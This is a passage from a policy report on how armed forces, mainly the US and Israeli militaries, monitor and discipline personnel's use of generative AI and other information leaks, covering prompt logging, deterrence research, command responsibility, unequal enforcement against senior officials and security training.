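Morpheus would have missed several of the cases above. It excludes reservists, such as the man the BBC identified and the looter from Rafah. It also scans only public accounts, so soldiers can avoid it by making their accounts private. Private accounts are still vulnerable to the enemy. Israel's security services have warned that Iranian and Hamas operatives use fake Hebrew-language profiles to approach soldiers.

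The system also looks for secrets, so it may miss a video of a humiliated prisoner that reveals none. Misbar (2025), a fact-checking site, asked whether Morpheus would protect information or block evidence of war crimes. Nobody has shown that the army uses it to block such evidence, but an officer who tells a soldier to delete a video can destroy evidence without intending to. Before ordering the deletion, the officer should save a copy and send anything that may show a crime to the military police.

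In July 2026, Palestinian media circulated a soldiers' video of a blindfolded man tied to a broomstick. The army first said it was unfamiliar with the details, then confirmed the video and opened a command inquiry, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF probes video showing blindfolded Palestinian tied in Gaza*.

### The colonel who texted a screen

In October 2024 Kevin Luke, a retired US Army colonel working as a civilian employee at U.S. Central Command in Florida, texted a woman he knew online, offering her a glimpse of his job. He then sent her a photograph of a classified email on his screen. The email gave the targets, date, method and objective of a planned American operation.

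Luke pleaded guilty a year later, and in February 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to 24 months in prison, as Brading reports in *Former Army colonel sentenced 24 months for unauthorized disclosure of classified information*. The maximum was ten years. He was a civilian by then, so his case went to an ordinary federal court.

The evidence against Luke was strong. He had written the email and marked it Secret himself. According to Brading's earlier account, *AFOSI, FBI nets guilty plea in classified info leak*, he had also signed a nondisclosure agreement several times, and he admitted knowing that his phone was not authorised for classified material and that the woman was not cleared to see it. Brading does not explain how investigators learned of the message. Network monitoring does not detect a private phone photographing a screen, so although the case is good evidence that such a leak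 can be proved once someone finds it, it does not show that monitoring will find it.

A classified paragraph typed into a public chatbot could leave similar proof, since the provider may hold the text and the account details. Investigators would need legal process to get them, and military judges have been able to issue warrants for stored communications since 2019. But investigators would first need a reason to suspect someone, and other people are much less likely to hear about a message sent to a chatbot than one sent to a stranger on a dating site.

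### Photographs that reveal a crime

In late 2003 American guards at Abu Ghraib prison, near Baghdad, photographed one another abusing and humiliating Iraqi prisoners. The International Committee of the Red Cross complained to American commanders about treatment at the prison that autumn. A serious criminal investigation began only in January 2004, when Specialist Joseph Darby, a military policeman, gave Army investigators a disc of the pictures. The American network CBS showed some of them to the public in April. Courts-martial convicted eleven soldiers, and Specialist Charles Graner, who appeared in many of the photographs, was sentenced to ten years in prison.

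The pictures were both part of the abuse and the best evidence of it. American commanders in the region later forbade troops to photograph detainees except on official duty. The rule is reasonable, because the Geneva Conventions protect prisoners from public curiosity and the photographs were degrading. But it also prohibits a guard from filming a beating to report it. A commander who enforces only this rule will see fewer pictures, whether or not there is less abuse.

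The US government also resisted publishing further detainee photographs for over a decade, arguing that their release would endanger troops. Congress passed a law in 2009 that allowed the government to withhold them, and in 2016 the Pentagon released 198 of roughly 2,000.

Two cases from the Israeli detention camp Sde Teiman show how much evidence and its handling matter. One guard repeatedly struck bound and blindfolded prisoners, and some of this was recorded on his own phone, which the rules would have kept out of the camp. An officer from his unit reported him, and a military court convicted him under a plea bargain, according to the IDF's *Reservist Soldier Verdict For Abuse Against Prisoners at 'Sde Teiman'* (2025). The court sentenced him to seven months.

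In the other case, surveillance footage that reached a television station appeared to show soldiers abusing a detainee. Tomer-Yerushalmi acknowledged authorising the leak and resigned. The army charged five reservists but dropped the case in 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Israeli military drops charges against soldiers accused of sexually assaulting Palestinian detainee* (2026). The IDF's *The Military Advocate General's Decision to Withdraw the Indictment* (2026) says that later developments had weakened the army's ability to prove the charges and to ensure a fair trial. Haaretz reported more concretely that the detainee had been sent back to Gaza before testifying, which suggests that footage may not be enough for a conviction if prosecutors lose the witness.

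A rule that requires units to delete AI chats can destroy evidence of wrongdoing. If a superior dictates prompts for a false readiness report, the clerk's saved chat could be the only proof of who wanted the figures changed. A unit that routinely wipes chats after a data breach should first give a sealed copy to someone outside the chain of command.

### What an approved platform keeps

An AI platform can store every word of a prompt that people nearby can't see. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025), an August memorandum by Chief Information Officer Leonel Garciga, requires owners of AI systems and applications to capture prompts, outputs and later revisions in a form that an auditor can trace. They must also document how they decide which of these are official records.

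The memo is somewhat inconsistent about which user interactions count as official records. One paragraph requires system owners to retain all of them as official records, while under the next, prompts are only "potential records" and owners determine which ones qualify. The second approach is more workable. Under the first, owners would have to keep every interaction for as long as the retention schedules require, including prompts that rarely need to be preserved, such as a soldier's request for a synonym.

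The Army memo places its duties on the people who run the systems, not the soldiers who use them, and has no provision on discipline. It probably cannot bind the owners of GenAI.mil, which opened about four months later, because the Defense Department runs that platform, not the Army. Federal records law does bind them.

The memo also covers the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone may request federal records, including prompts and outputs that count as records. A journalist could therefore ask for the prompts behind a published Army report, although many would fall under the law's exemptions for personal privacy and internal deliberation.

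The notice that appears when people log in to Defense Department computers warns them that their communications and data are not private. It allows the department to monitor and search this material for purposes including law enforcement, counterintelligence and investigating personnel misconduct.

The wording of that notice has legal consequences. In *United States v. Long* (2006), the highest military court ruled that a Marine could expect some privacy from criminal investigators in emails on a government server about her fear of failing a drug test. The notice at the time described monitoring mainly as a way to protect and maintain the system. The department has since rewritten it to cover misconduct explicitly.

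The current notice protects confidential communications with lawyers, psychotherapists and clergy. A chatbot is none of these, so a soldier who uses GenAI.mil to describe a marriage breakdown or ask for help with a criminal charge should assume that an investigator could read the conversation.

Logs can also help honest users. If a commander suspects a lieutenant of lying about a figure in a report, the chat history may show that the chatbot invented it.

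Misuse can also affect a person's security clearance. In June 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which conducts background investigations for most of the US government, issued advice on unapproved AI use. For many users of these tools, clearance rules are a stronger means of control than courts-martial, because civilians and contractors need clearances too. The government's guidelines for granting clearances treat handling protected information on unauthorised equipment as a warning sign. They treat a violation more leniently if it was inadvertent and promptly reported, was not part of a pattern and led to no known compromise. A contractor who has pasted the wrong file into a chatbot therefore has some reason to tell a security officer the same day.

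### What the logs miss

Whether a force can see a disclosure depends on the route the information takes.

| How the information leaves | What the force can see |
|---|---|
| Pasted into GenAI.mil | The text, the user and the time |
| Pasted into a public chatbot on the duty network | The attempt, and the text if the force inspects encrypted traffic |
| Photographed on a duty screen with a private phone | At most, that the user opened the document |
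| Retyped into a private phone | At most, that the user opened the document |
| Typed from memory at home | Nothing, unless the provider or the user reveals it |

Only the first two routes leave a useful trace, and someone who wants to hide misuse will choose one of the others. Monitoring therefore catches careless users more reliably than deceitful ones. Retyping defeats software that looks for markings, because people rarely retype the "CUI" label. A log of prompts on GenAI.mil does not record what a user does with an answer after copying it.

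Even where logging works, the number of users makes false alarms a serious problem. James Mazol estimated that half a million people were using generative AI nearly every day in September 2026. If each sent ten prompts, that would make 5 million prompts a day. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 breaks a rule, and that a filter catches 90 per cent of these but wrongly flags one innocent prompt in 1,000. All of these rates are invented for illustration, and the last two would be good for a real filter. Each day the filter would flag 450 real breaches and about 5,000 harmless prompts, so only about one alert in twelve would be genuine. At fifteen minutes per alert, reviewing them would occupy about 170 people full time.

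A filter that flags fewer prompts misses more breaches, but flagging more causes reviewers to fall behind or start approving alerts without reading them. Filters also become outdated when the rules change. By the end of November, a filter built on the Marine Corps' data limit of January 2026 would have flagged every evaluation that Marines were then allowed to upload.

A force can reduce false alarms by limiting automatic alerts to things that software recognises well, such as classification markings. The software should warn the user before the prompt is sent, because most people will then fix an honest mistake themselves. Reviewers can then look at repeated attempts and at a random sample of other prompts.

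### Does the risk of being caught deter people?

The criminologist Daniel Nagin's research review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more than the severity of the punishment, and that lengthening already long prison sentences adds little. Most of the evidence concerns civilian crime and policing, so it applies only loosely to a staff officer with a deadline. But the conclusion fits the Gaza videos. Yesh Din, cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that 0.17 per cent of military investigations from three Gaza operations between 2014 and 2022 had led to prosecution. A heavier maximum sentence would not have frightened soldiers who knew this record.

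Drug testing is the closest military parallel. The American forces expanded random urine tests after autopsies found traces of drugs in some of those killed in a 1981 crash on the aircraft carrier USS Nimitz. In surveys of service members, the share who reported using illegal drugs in the past month fell from about 28 per cent in 1980 to about 3 per cent in 1998. Testing does not explain the whole decline, because drug use also fell among civilians and the services expelled users and recruited more selectively. Still, testing gave everyone a real chance of being caught on any working day, and laboratories confirmed a positive result with a second, more exact test before anyone was punished.

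A random review of GenAI.mil prompts could work similarly, with a person reading each flagged prompt before a commander hears of it. However, a urine test detects a drug wherever the soldier took it, and no equivalent test exists for chatbot use on a private phone. If personnel risk detection only on the approved platform, monitoring may push the riskiest prompts elsewhere.

Certainty of punishment does not always work, either. A probation programme in Hawaii called HOPE responded to every missed appointment or failed drug test with a few days in jail. In a randomised trial published in 2009, its participants were 55 per cent less likely than others on probation to be arrested for a new crime. When researchers tried the approach in four other places, they found no overall benefit.

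Some rule-breakers may also not see their actions as misconduct. Israel Hayom (2024) quoted an Israeli soldier who had posted many videos until the army told him to stop. He said he had wanted to raise morale at home and did not regret it. A team appointed by the Israeli chief of staff blamed such breaches on fatigue in the units and recommended stricter discipline. The sociologists Levy and Lerer (2025), in *מאבקי זהות מתחפשים לבעיית משמעת* ("Identity struggles disguised as a discipline problem"), argue instead that defiant posts are a symptom of struggles over identity within the army, which stricter discipline would not resolve. If they are right, detection alone would have limited effect on these soldiers. Most AI misuse, such as pasting a roster into a chatbot, is easier to deter because it is rarely meant as defiance.

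### What monitoring discourages

Monitoring can also discourage behaviour that a force wants. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by nearly 30 per cent after the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in June 2013. The study could not identify individual readers or their reasons, but the timing suggests that people avoided lawful reading because it might look bad. An intelligence analyst might likewise hesitate to ask an approved chatbot how a particular bomb works, although the job requires it.

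Surveillance may encourage rule-breaking. In *Stripped of Agency* (2022), Chase Thiel and colleagues gave American workers tasks in which they could cheat, and those told that they were being monitored electronically cheated more. The researchers concluded that monitored people felt less responsible for their own conduct, though the effect was weaker among those who thought their employer treated them fairly. Soldiers risk far more than participants in such a study, so the finding is only a reason to doubt that more monitoring always produces more compliance.

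Monitoring poses the greatest risk to people who report wrongdoing. American law protects service members' lawful complaints to Congress and to inspectors general. But if a sergeant used GenAI.mil to draft a complaint about a battalion commander, the commander's staff might request the sergeant's prompts on a pretext. A sergeant who fears this may decide not to complain, or may write the complaint on a public chatbot and disclose its details to an outside company. Joseph Darby, the soldier who reported the abuse at Abu Ghraib, gave his disc of photographs to criminal investigators because he did not trust the guards around him, and asked to remain anonymous.

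Forces can limit this danger by controlling who may read the logs. Security staff outside the unit could handle automatic alerts, while a commander who wants one person's chat history would have to give a lawyer a written reason. The system should also record each search, so that an inspector general can see who has read a complainant's prompts. Users need to know these rules in advance, including how long the force keeps their prompts, because people who have to guess are likely to assume the worst and use AI on their own phones instead.

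## The responsibility of supervisors and commanders

Security software can record what people type on a force's own systems, but it takes a sergeant or officer to notice that a clerk has started to behave oddly. The military hierarchy holds sergeants and officers responsible for what they see and for some of what they miss.

Under the US Army's regulation on command, a commander is responsible for everything the unit does or fails to do. Commanders can delegate a task, but they remain responsible for it. They can face severe consequences even when they are not personally at fault. In August 2017 the US Navy removed Vice Admiral Joseph Aucoin from command of its Seventh Fleet because it had lost confidence in his ability to command. Two of the fleet's destroyers had collided with merchant ships, killing 17 sailors, though Aucoin had not been aboard either ship.

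To punish a superior rather than just remove them from a post, the force has to show that they personally failed, usually through dereliction of duty. This normally means showing that the superior knew or should have known of the problem and failed to act. That wording is best known from the law of war crimes. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, applies it to commanders whose troops commit atrocities. A force would not invoke the treaty over a roster pasted into a chatbot, but the reasoning is similar at every level: the superior controlled the people involved, had or should have had the information, and did less than a reasonable officer would have done.

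American rules on generative AI mostly hold the user responsible. The phrase "sole responsibility" in the Army's 2024 memorandum does not relieve supervisors of their own responsibility, because a chief information officer's guidance cannot cancel a commander's duties. The user and the superior are responsible for different failings. A clerk who pastes medical records into a public chatbot is responsible for doing so, and the clerk's commander may be responsible for failing to act if the commander heard about it in March and had still done nothing by June.

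### The Teixeira leak

After Airman First Class Jack Teixeira leaked classified documents, the US Air Force also investigated the people around him. He maintained computer systems at the 102nd Intelligence Wing, an Air National Guard unit in Massachusetts. He had a top secret clearance because the networks carried intelligence, but his job did not require him to read it. From 2022 he passed classified reports to a group on Discord, a chat service. He first typed out passages, then took printed documents home and photographed them. The FBI arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty to six federal charges and received 15 years in prison.

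In a December 2023 report on the unit, the Air Force inspector general found that Teixeira himself was the main cause of the leaks. *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks* (Benjamin, 2023) explains that investigators also blamed a poor security culture and unit members who had intentionally failed to report their concerns. Three people in Teixeira's supervisory chain had known of as many as four incidents.

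| Date | What people in the unit saw | What supervisors did |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | Teixeira was viewing intelligence on top secret websites | A supervisor heard about it but made no written record |
| 15 September 2022 | He was copying intelligence onto a sticky note | They told him to stop taking notes, but nobody established what the note said or whether he had destroyed it |
| 25 October 2022 | He asked very specific questions at an intelligence briefing | They ordered him to stop his "deep dives" and offered to help him retrain for another job |
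| 30 January 2023 | A master sergeant saw him viewing intelligence unrelated to his job | They wrote a memo for the file |

Some members of the unit knew more than the rest and deliberately withheld the full details from security officials because they feared an overreaction. Others may not have recognised a breach. The Department of the Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit* lists among the indirect causes inconsistent guidance on reporting incidents and a habit of confusing access to a classified system with a need to know what was on it. The unit had encouraged this confusion by inviting its computer staff to weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. An airman who attended these briefings with his superiors' approval could easily seem keen rather than dangerous.

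The inspectors judged that a full report to security officials would probably have shortened the leak by several months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*. The dates make this estimate plausible, because Teixeira began posting photographs of whole documents around January 2023, about four months after his supervisors saw him with the sticky note.

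Beginning in September 2023, the Air National Guard took action against 15 people, from staff sergeant to colonel, for dereliction of duty, with measures ranging from removal from a post to non-judicial punishment. Colonel Sean Riley, the wing commander, lost his command. Colonel Enrique Dovalo, who led the wing's intelligence group, received administrative action over the group's culture and its compliance with policy. Two commanders who were already suspended lost their posts permanently, and the Air Force gave the group's mission to other units.

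The investigators had found no evidence that anyone in Teixeira's supervisory chain knew he was leaking, so the service disciplined supervisors for their own omissions, such as failing to report what they had seen or to inspect the areas they commanded. The penalties showed supervisors elsewhere that keeping quiet could end their careers, but did not address the fear that had kept these supervisors quiet. A sergeant who expects security officials to ruin a promising airman over a sticky note still has a reason to handle the matter privately.

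### Why AI use is harder to supervise

Teixeira's colleagues could see the misconduct and knew it was wrong. He sat on a shared floor, where someone walking past could tell that a computer technician should not be reading intelligence reports. Supervision was weakest on the night shift, when a few people had the building largely to themselves and the unit had no controls on what they printed.

Supervisors do not see most AI use as it happens, even in a crowded office. They see the finished memo but rarely the prompt behind it. An open chat window is no sign of misuse, because the Secretary of Defense has told everyone to use these tools. GenAI.mil stores prompts, but a force that restricts access to those logs to protect complainants cannot fairly blame supervisors for not having read them.

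With generative AI, a supervisor's higher rank is also less likely to mean greater expertise. The master sergeant in Teixeira's unit understood the airman's job at least as well as the airman did. But a lieutenant colonel who has used a chatbot twice may be supervising a specialist who uses one all day and knows which kinds of question it answers badly. The colonel might have to ask the specialist whether the output is reliable, which leaves the specialist checking their own work. What an officer "should have known" depends on what a reasonable officer in that post would know, and at present such an officer would know little about generative AI. Training could raise that standard, and a commander who had passed a proper course could no longer plead ignorance.

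Before chatbots, a badly written memo was a sign that its author had not understood the subject, and a supervisor who knew little about the subject could still send it back. A chatbot can hide that misunderstanding by fixing the writing.

### Pressure to use the tools

Supervisors also have orders to promote the tools. In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the department that called for an "AI first" force and set new development timelines. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, the strategy also directed the department to measure how new AI capabilities affect its missions. The strategy redefined "Responsible AI", the department's term for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, to include using models without company restrictions that might limit lawful military uses.

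Senior officials present time savings as the goal. Emil Michael, for example, cited a report to Congress that once took 200 hours and now takes five. Fortune (2026) cites GAO figures showing that the number of reports Congress requires rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020. If AI saved 195 hours on each, which is unlikely, the department would save 273,000 hours a year, or the work of about 130 people. Such savings are tempting, but Congress uses these reports to oversee the department, so an invented figure in one could mislead the people who set its budget.

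Michael's example is compatible with careful checking, since a chatbot may save most of the 195 hours on formatting and on rewriting last year's text. But an officer who hears it will want to finish in five hours too, and checking is the easiest step to shorten. The principle of "knew or should have known" applies to the senior officer who sets the deadline. If a colonel gives a major half a day for a report that used to take a week, and tells the major to use AI, the colonel should foresee that some figures will go unchecked, so an investigation that examines only the major's conduct misses part of the cause.

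A captain who wants to be cautious about AI has little support. The Army's guidance discourages bans, and headquarters can count users far more easily than it can measure how carefully they work. A unit with many users and several hidden errors will look better in a briefing than a unit with fewer users and no errors. Commanders who limit AI to certain tasks need protection from their superiors, such as a general's written statement that these limits do not count as resistance to the strategy.

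### What a commander can fairly answer for

Commanders see too little to reasonably answer for each prompt, but they can answer for the conditions in which people write them, starting with a list of permitted tasks. A company commander might write that clerks may use GenAI.mil to draft award citations and summarise unclassified regulations, but not to calculate ammunition needs or decide who is fit for duty. The list gives supervisors a standard to check against, as Teixeira's job description did for the master sergeant. Even a supervisor who cannot judge whether a prompt is good can recognise a forbidden use, such as calculating ammunition needs with a chatbot, if the author admits it or the platform holds the record.

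A commander can also choose a few documents at random and ask their authors to explain them and produce the sources, which requires no knowledge of AI. Suppose one document in 20 contains a serious unchecked error and the commander examines ten a month. The chance of finding at least one error is about 40 per cent in the first month and 95 per cent over six months. If the commander recognises only half of the errors, the six-month figure falls to 78 per cent, so the commander would probably still discover that the unit has a problem. Sampling cannot catch every mistake, and a wrong figure may reach headquarters before the commander finds it. But sampling gives subordinates a reason to expect questions about any document they submit.

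Commanders should have to report errors promptly, to security staff if protected information has leaked and to higher headquarters if others may have relied on a false statement. The Teixeira case suggests that an order to report is not enough. Supervisors also need to know what will happen to a subordinate who makes a mistake, so security officials should publish their usual response to a first, honest one. Headquarters must avoid ranking units by the number of errors they report, because the worst units would soon stop reporting them.

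Suppose a chatbot invents the number of working trucks in a company, a lieutenant copies the number into a readiness report, and the captain signs it. If the captain knew that the lieutenant never checked such numbers, the captain was derelict, probably wilfully. If battalion headquarters had already returned two reports with invented numbers, the captain should have known, and a charge of negligence would be reasonable. But if this was the lieutenant's first such error, and the captain had listed the permitted tasks, sampled the work and reported the error on discovering it, punishing the captain would be unjust and would teach other captains to hide mistakes. The captain's superior could still write a poor evaluation, because evaluations and removals have a much looser standard than offences.

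### Who oversees AI use in the Pentagon

Captains who have to write such lists would benefit from common guidance, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is mainly responsible for providing it. CDAO issues policy on responsible AI, and the services and agencies carry it out. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. CDAO has a Responsible AI Division, but in February 2026 the office had filled only three of its ten authorised responsible-AI posts, according to a GAO review reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

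The department's main working group, the Responsible AI Working Council, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), officials said they had other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that the council could have helped solve problems they had during that period. The Air Force, for instance, was building its own system for governing AI and had trouble learning how others had done it. The council still had no charter setting out who does what. The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to define the council's roles and meeting schedule and to deal with the staff shortage.

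The ten people help the rest of the department assess and monitor AI systems. Supervising the 1.7 million GenAI.mil users was never their job, and they would be too few to do it. The vacancies therefore do not explain why a particular clerk broke a rule, but they may help explain why supervisors in different services have to work out the same answers separately. GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said no requirements for their system matched the department's responsible-AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the output. Ten hand-picked cases cannot represent the 378 that the department had counted by February 2026, and not all ten were chatbots. Still, a captain in an ordinary unit is unlikely to know more than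 these respondents, who worked with the systems.

The office has also moved down the hierarchy. When the department created it in 2021, it reported directly to the deputy secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* describes this arrangement as meant to produce an "empowered" office. In August 2025 the department placed it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, the post that Michael holds. Some analysts warned that this could bury its work. Andrew Mapes, the office's acting second-in-command, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had let it work much more quickly. Both could be right, because the change may well speed up the delivery of tools, but it also puts the official who publicises the number of users in charge of the people who should warn when the tools are being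 used badly.

GAO had already recommended that the department assign someone to finish defining and identifying its AI workforce. The department only partly agreed, and the recommendation was still open in September 2025. Until the department completes that work, it cannot easily tell a commander which people in a unit are qualified to judge AI output.

### The Defense Secretary's Signal messages

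Superiors set an example by their conduct. Hegseth broke one of the department's rules on messaging apps nine months before he told everyone to use AI. On 14 March 2025 the head of U.S. Central Command emailed him details of planned strikes on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The email was marked Secret and not to be shared with foreign nationals. At 11.44 the next morning, about two hours before the strikes began, Hegseth sent operational details from a personal phone to a Signal group of 19 members. The group included Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of The Atlantic, whom the national security adviser had added by mistake.

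The DoD Inspector General (2025) compared Hegseth's messages with the email and found that some of the information matched what Central Command had classified as Secret, including the number of crewed aircraft and their strike times. Hegseth declined an interview but stated in writing that the message was an unclassified summary. The inspectors accepted that Hegseth, as the department's highest classification authority, could decide that the details needed no classification. They still concluded that he had broken the department's instruction on unapproved apps, which also bars the use of personal devices for official business. His office had also failed to keep the messages as official records, and some had been deleted automatically.

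Hegseth could not claim he lacked approved equipment. A communications specialist with access to classified and unclassified channels accompanies the secretary everywhere, and one was in the secure room at Hegseth's home immediately before and during the strikes. The Romanian team that sent official information on personal devices had no such help.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called the report a "TOTAL exoneration" and said it proved that no classified information had been shared, according to Breaking Defense's *Signalgate IG report*. His description is defensible only for classification. It leaves out the warning that the messages could have endangered American pilots, as well as the finding on the instruction, which rested on Hegseth's own account of having used a personal phone, according to *Pentagon Inspector General Releases Report on Hegseth’s Signal Use* (McBrien, 2025).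 A department lawyer sent the inspectors further context but no supporting documents, so they printed the comments without relying on them.

The inspectors made no recommendation about Hegseth's use of Signal because they considered it one instance of a department-wide problem. Their companion report recommended better training for senior officials. The only recommendation in this report went to Central Command, which had not marked the classification of each paragraph in its email. The inspectors' reasoning makes sense for an audit, since they want to fix causes. To a junior officer, however, it may look as if a headquarters had to review its paperwork because Hegseth had used the wrong phone. There was also no obvious person to penalize him. He is a civilian, so the military code does not apply to him, and the acting inspector general, Steven Stebbins, addressed the report to him.

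### Special permission for ChatGPT

A similar case occurred at a civilian agency. Madhu Gottumukkala became acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects federal networks, in May 2025. CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, blocked ChatGPT for other staff at the time, but Gottumukkala got special permission to use it, which he had requested soon after arriving. According to four officials quoted anonymously in Politico's *Trump’s acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files into a public version* (2026), he uploaded contracting documents to ChatGPT that were unclassified but marked "for official use only", meaning they were not for public release.

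Automatic sensors flagged the uploads several times in the first week of August. Senior officials then reviewed the possible harm, and the agency's chief information officer and chief lawyer met Gottumukkala to discuss the rules. Politico could not establish what the review concluded. A CISA spokeswoman said that Gottumukkala had used ChatGPT briefly, with the department's controls in place. She said he last used it in mid-July, under a temporary exception that some other employees also had. That date is hard to reconcile with the August alerts, unless the sensors flagged earlier uploads late.

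The software worked as intended, regardless of who the user was. Raising the matter afterwards was harder, because two of the people who had to do so worked for Gottumukkala. In January 2026 Gottumukkala tried to remove the chief information officer, but other political appointees stopped it. Politico does not link this to the uploads, but any official in that position would see the risk of pressing a complaint against the boss. Department policy allows penalties ranging from retraining to the loss of a security clearance, but no penalty for Gottumukkala has been announced.

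Exceptions of this kind are sometimes necessary, because the head of a cyber agency may need to know what a popular chatbot can do. But the permission should state when it expires and what data the holder may enter, since testing ChatGPT does not require real contracting documents. Someone outside the holder's chain of command should review how the permission is used.

### What unequal enforcement does to compliance

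American troops say "different spanks for different ranks", meaning that senior people are punished more lightly than junior ones. Nobody has measured whether the Signal affair made troops less careful with messaging apps or AI, so evidence of such an effect has to come from other settings.

The psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 residents of Chicago for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). People who saw the authorities as legitimate were more likely to obey the law, and legitimacy mattered more than the perceived risk of being caught. Whether people saw the authorities as legitimate depended heavily on whether they thought the authorities treated people fairly. Soldiers have stronger reasons to obey than city residents, because disobedience can end in confinement. But a rule about prompts on private phones depends on voluntary compliance much more than a rule about boots, so perceived unfairness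 could weaken compliance with it more.

*Contagion and Differentiation in Unethical Behavior* (2009), by Francesca Gino, Shahar Ayal and Dan Ariely, suggests that it also matters who breaks the rule. Students solved number puzzles for money in a room where an actor openly cheated. They cheated more when the actor seemed to be from their own university, and less when the actor wore a rival university's shirt. A battalion commander who pastes rosters into a public chatbot may therefore influence the unit's clerks more than a cabinet secretary who does the same, because the commander belongs to their unit. Some troops may regard politicians as outsiders and take pride in being stricter. The experiment is only weak evidence for this idea because it involved strangers and small sums.

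Rule-breaking by senior leaders also gives defendants an argument. Kristian Saucier, a sailor on the submarine USS Alexandria, used a phone to photograph classified areas of the vessel, including its reactor compartment. At his sentencing in 2016, his lawyers pointed out that Hillary Clinton had faced no charges for handling classified emails on a private server as Secretary of State. The cases differed in important ways, including evidence that Saucier had destroyed equipment after investigators called. The judge sentenced him to a year in prison, well below the five years or more that prosecutors wanted, but it is impossible to tell whether the comparison helped. President Trump pardoned him in 2018. A soldier facing non-judicial punishment for using a private chatbot could similarly point to Hegseth's phone, and the company commander would have to respond in front of the other soldiers.

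The Secretary may decide what is classified and a private may not, but that does not explain why the ban on personal devices should bind only the private. A force could avoid this double standard by sending cases about senior leaders to an authority they do not supervise, and by publishing anonymous outcomes for AI breaches by rank. The figures would show whether colonels mostly received retraining while corporals mostly lost pay for the same act, and commanders would have to justify any such difference or end it.

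## Training

A clerk who faces punishment for putting the wrong file into a chatbot can fairly ask whether anyone explained which files were wrong, but explaining is only part of training. Training can tell people a rule, teach them a skill or form a habit, and success at one does not guarantee the others. For example, a clerk may know that patient records must stay out of GenAI.mil but be unable to find the one patient record in a folder of forty files. Another clerk may be able to find it but lack the habit of looking before every upload, including when rushed.

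Most computer security training only explains the rules. When armies teach soldiers to unload a rifle, instructors explain the rule and then make recruits practise until they can do it in the dark. On operations, a sergeant at the gate may also watch each returning soldier point the weapon into a barrel of sand and check the chamber.

### The yearly cyber course

For years, American troops had to take an annual online course called the Cyber Awareness Challenge, in which animated characters quizzed them on network security, identity protection and phishing. One expert quoted in DefenseScoop's *Commanders now responsible for cybersecurity training after Army cuts online course requirement* called it the "butt of all jokes" among troops. Sarah Cleveland, a retired colonel and former Air Force cyber officer, thought it was "crazy" to expect yearly training to prepare anyone for threats that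 change so quickly. Retired Rear Admiral Mark Montgomery believed the course could have worked, but said that people uninterested in online training stay that way unless a dedicated instructor works with them.

Some soldiers have received certificates for online courses they never took. In *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College quote an officer whose squads had their brightest soldier take an online course nine times, so that all nine members had a certificate. Wong had earlier calculated that company commanders had 256 days a year for training but orders that would take 297 days to carry out. A high completion rate may therefore reflect how well a unit handles paperwork rather than how many of its members took the course.

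Troops kept publishing their running routes despite official warnings, even while they were taking the yearly course. The course may still have helped, since nobody knows what they would have posted without it. Tests of behaviour are better evidence of whether such training works.

### Tests that tricked soldiers

In 2004 Aaron Ferguson, who taught at the US Military Academy at West Point, emailed 512 cadets in the name of an invented colonel. The message mentioned a problem with their grades and told them to click on a link. In *Fostering E-Mail Security Awareness* (2005), he reports that about 80 per cent did so. Among first-year cadets the figure was 90 per cent, even though they had recently received four hours of computer security instruction. They had also spent months learning to obey senior officers, and this habit outweighed the instruction.

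In 2018, researchers from the NATO StratCom COE, a centre in Riga that studies propaganda and online influence, joined the "red team", the group that plays the enemy, during a military exercise in an allied country. *The Current Digital Arena and Its Risks to Serving Military Personnel* (Bay and Biteniece, 2019) describes how the team spent three to four weeks preparing. The team set up Facebook pages about the exercise, closed discussion groups and five false profiles, four of which impersonated real members of the armed forces. Advertisements drew soldiers to the pages. Facebook's "suggested friends" feature then helped the team map whole units from a single member.

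The researchers identified everyone in certain units, located several battalions and learned when troops would move. All the soldiers they deceived through direct contact gave them phone numbers, email addresses and pictures of equipment. The soldiers also disclosed more in these conversations than anyone could find on their social media accounts, which is a reason to worry about chatbots, which also work through conversation. *Attacking Soldiers on Social Media* (Schneier, 2019) quotes Wired magazine's report that the team identified 150 soldiers and induced some to leave their positions against orders. The operation cost about $60.

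The team kept its exact methods secret and did not publish how many soldiers had ignored its messages. It also did not compare soldiers who had recently had security training with those who had not. The experiment is good evidence that an enemy could do this cheaply, but these gaps mean it shows little about what training achieves. Some members of the force responded well. They reported several fake pages and profiles to Facebook, and once a warning about a fake page circulated. The centre concluded that better training and stricter control would have to address the human weaknesses, while companies would have to fix features such as suggested friends.

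### A trial with 19,500 hospital employees

The best recent evidence on awareness training comes from a randomised trial at a large civilian hospital system in California, described in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). Over eight months, Grant Ho and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees. Employees in the training groups who clicked on a bad link saw a lesson on phishing, while those in the control group saw only an error page.

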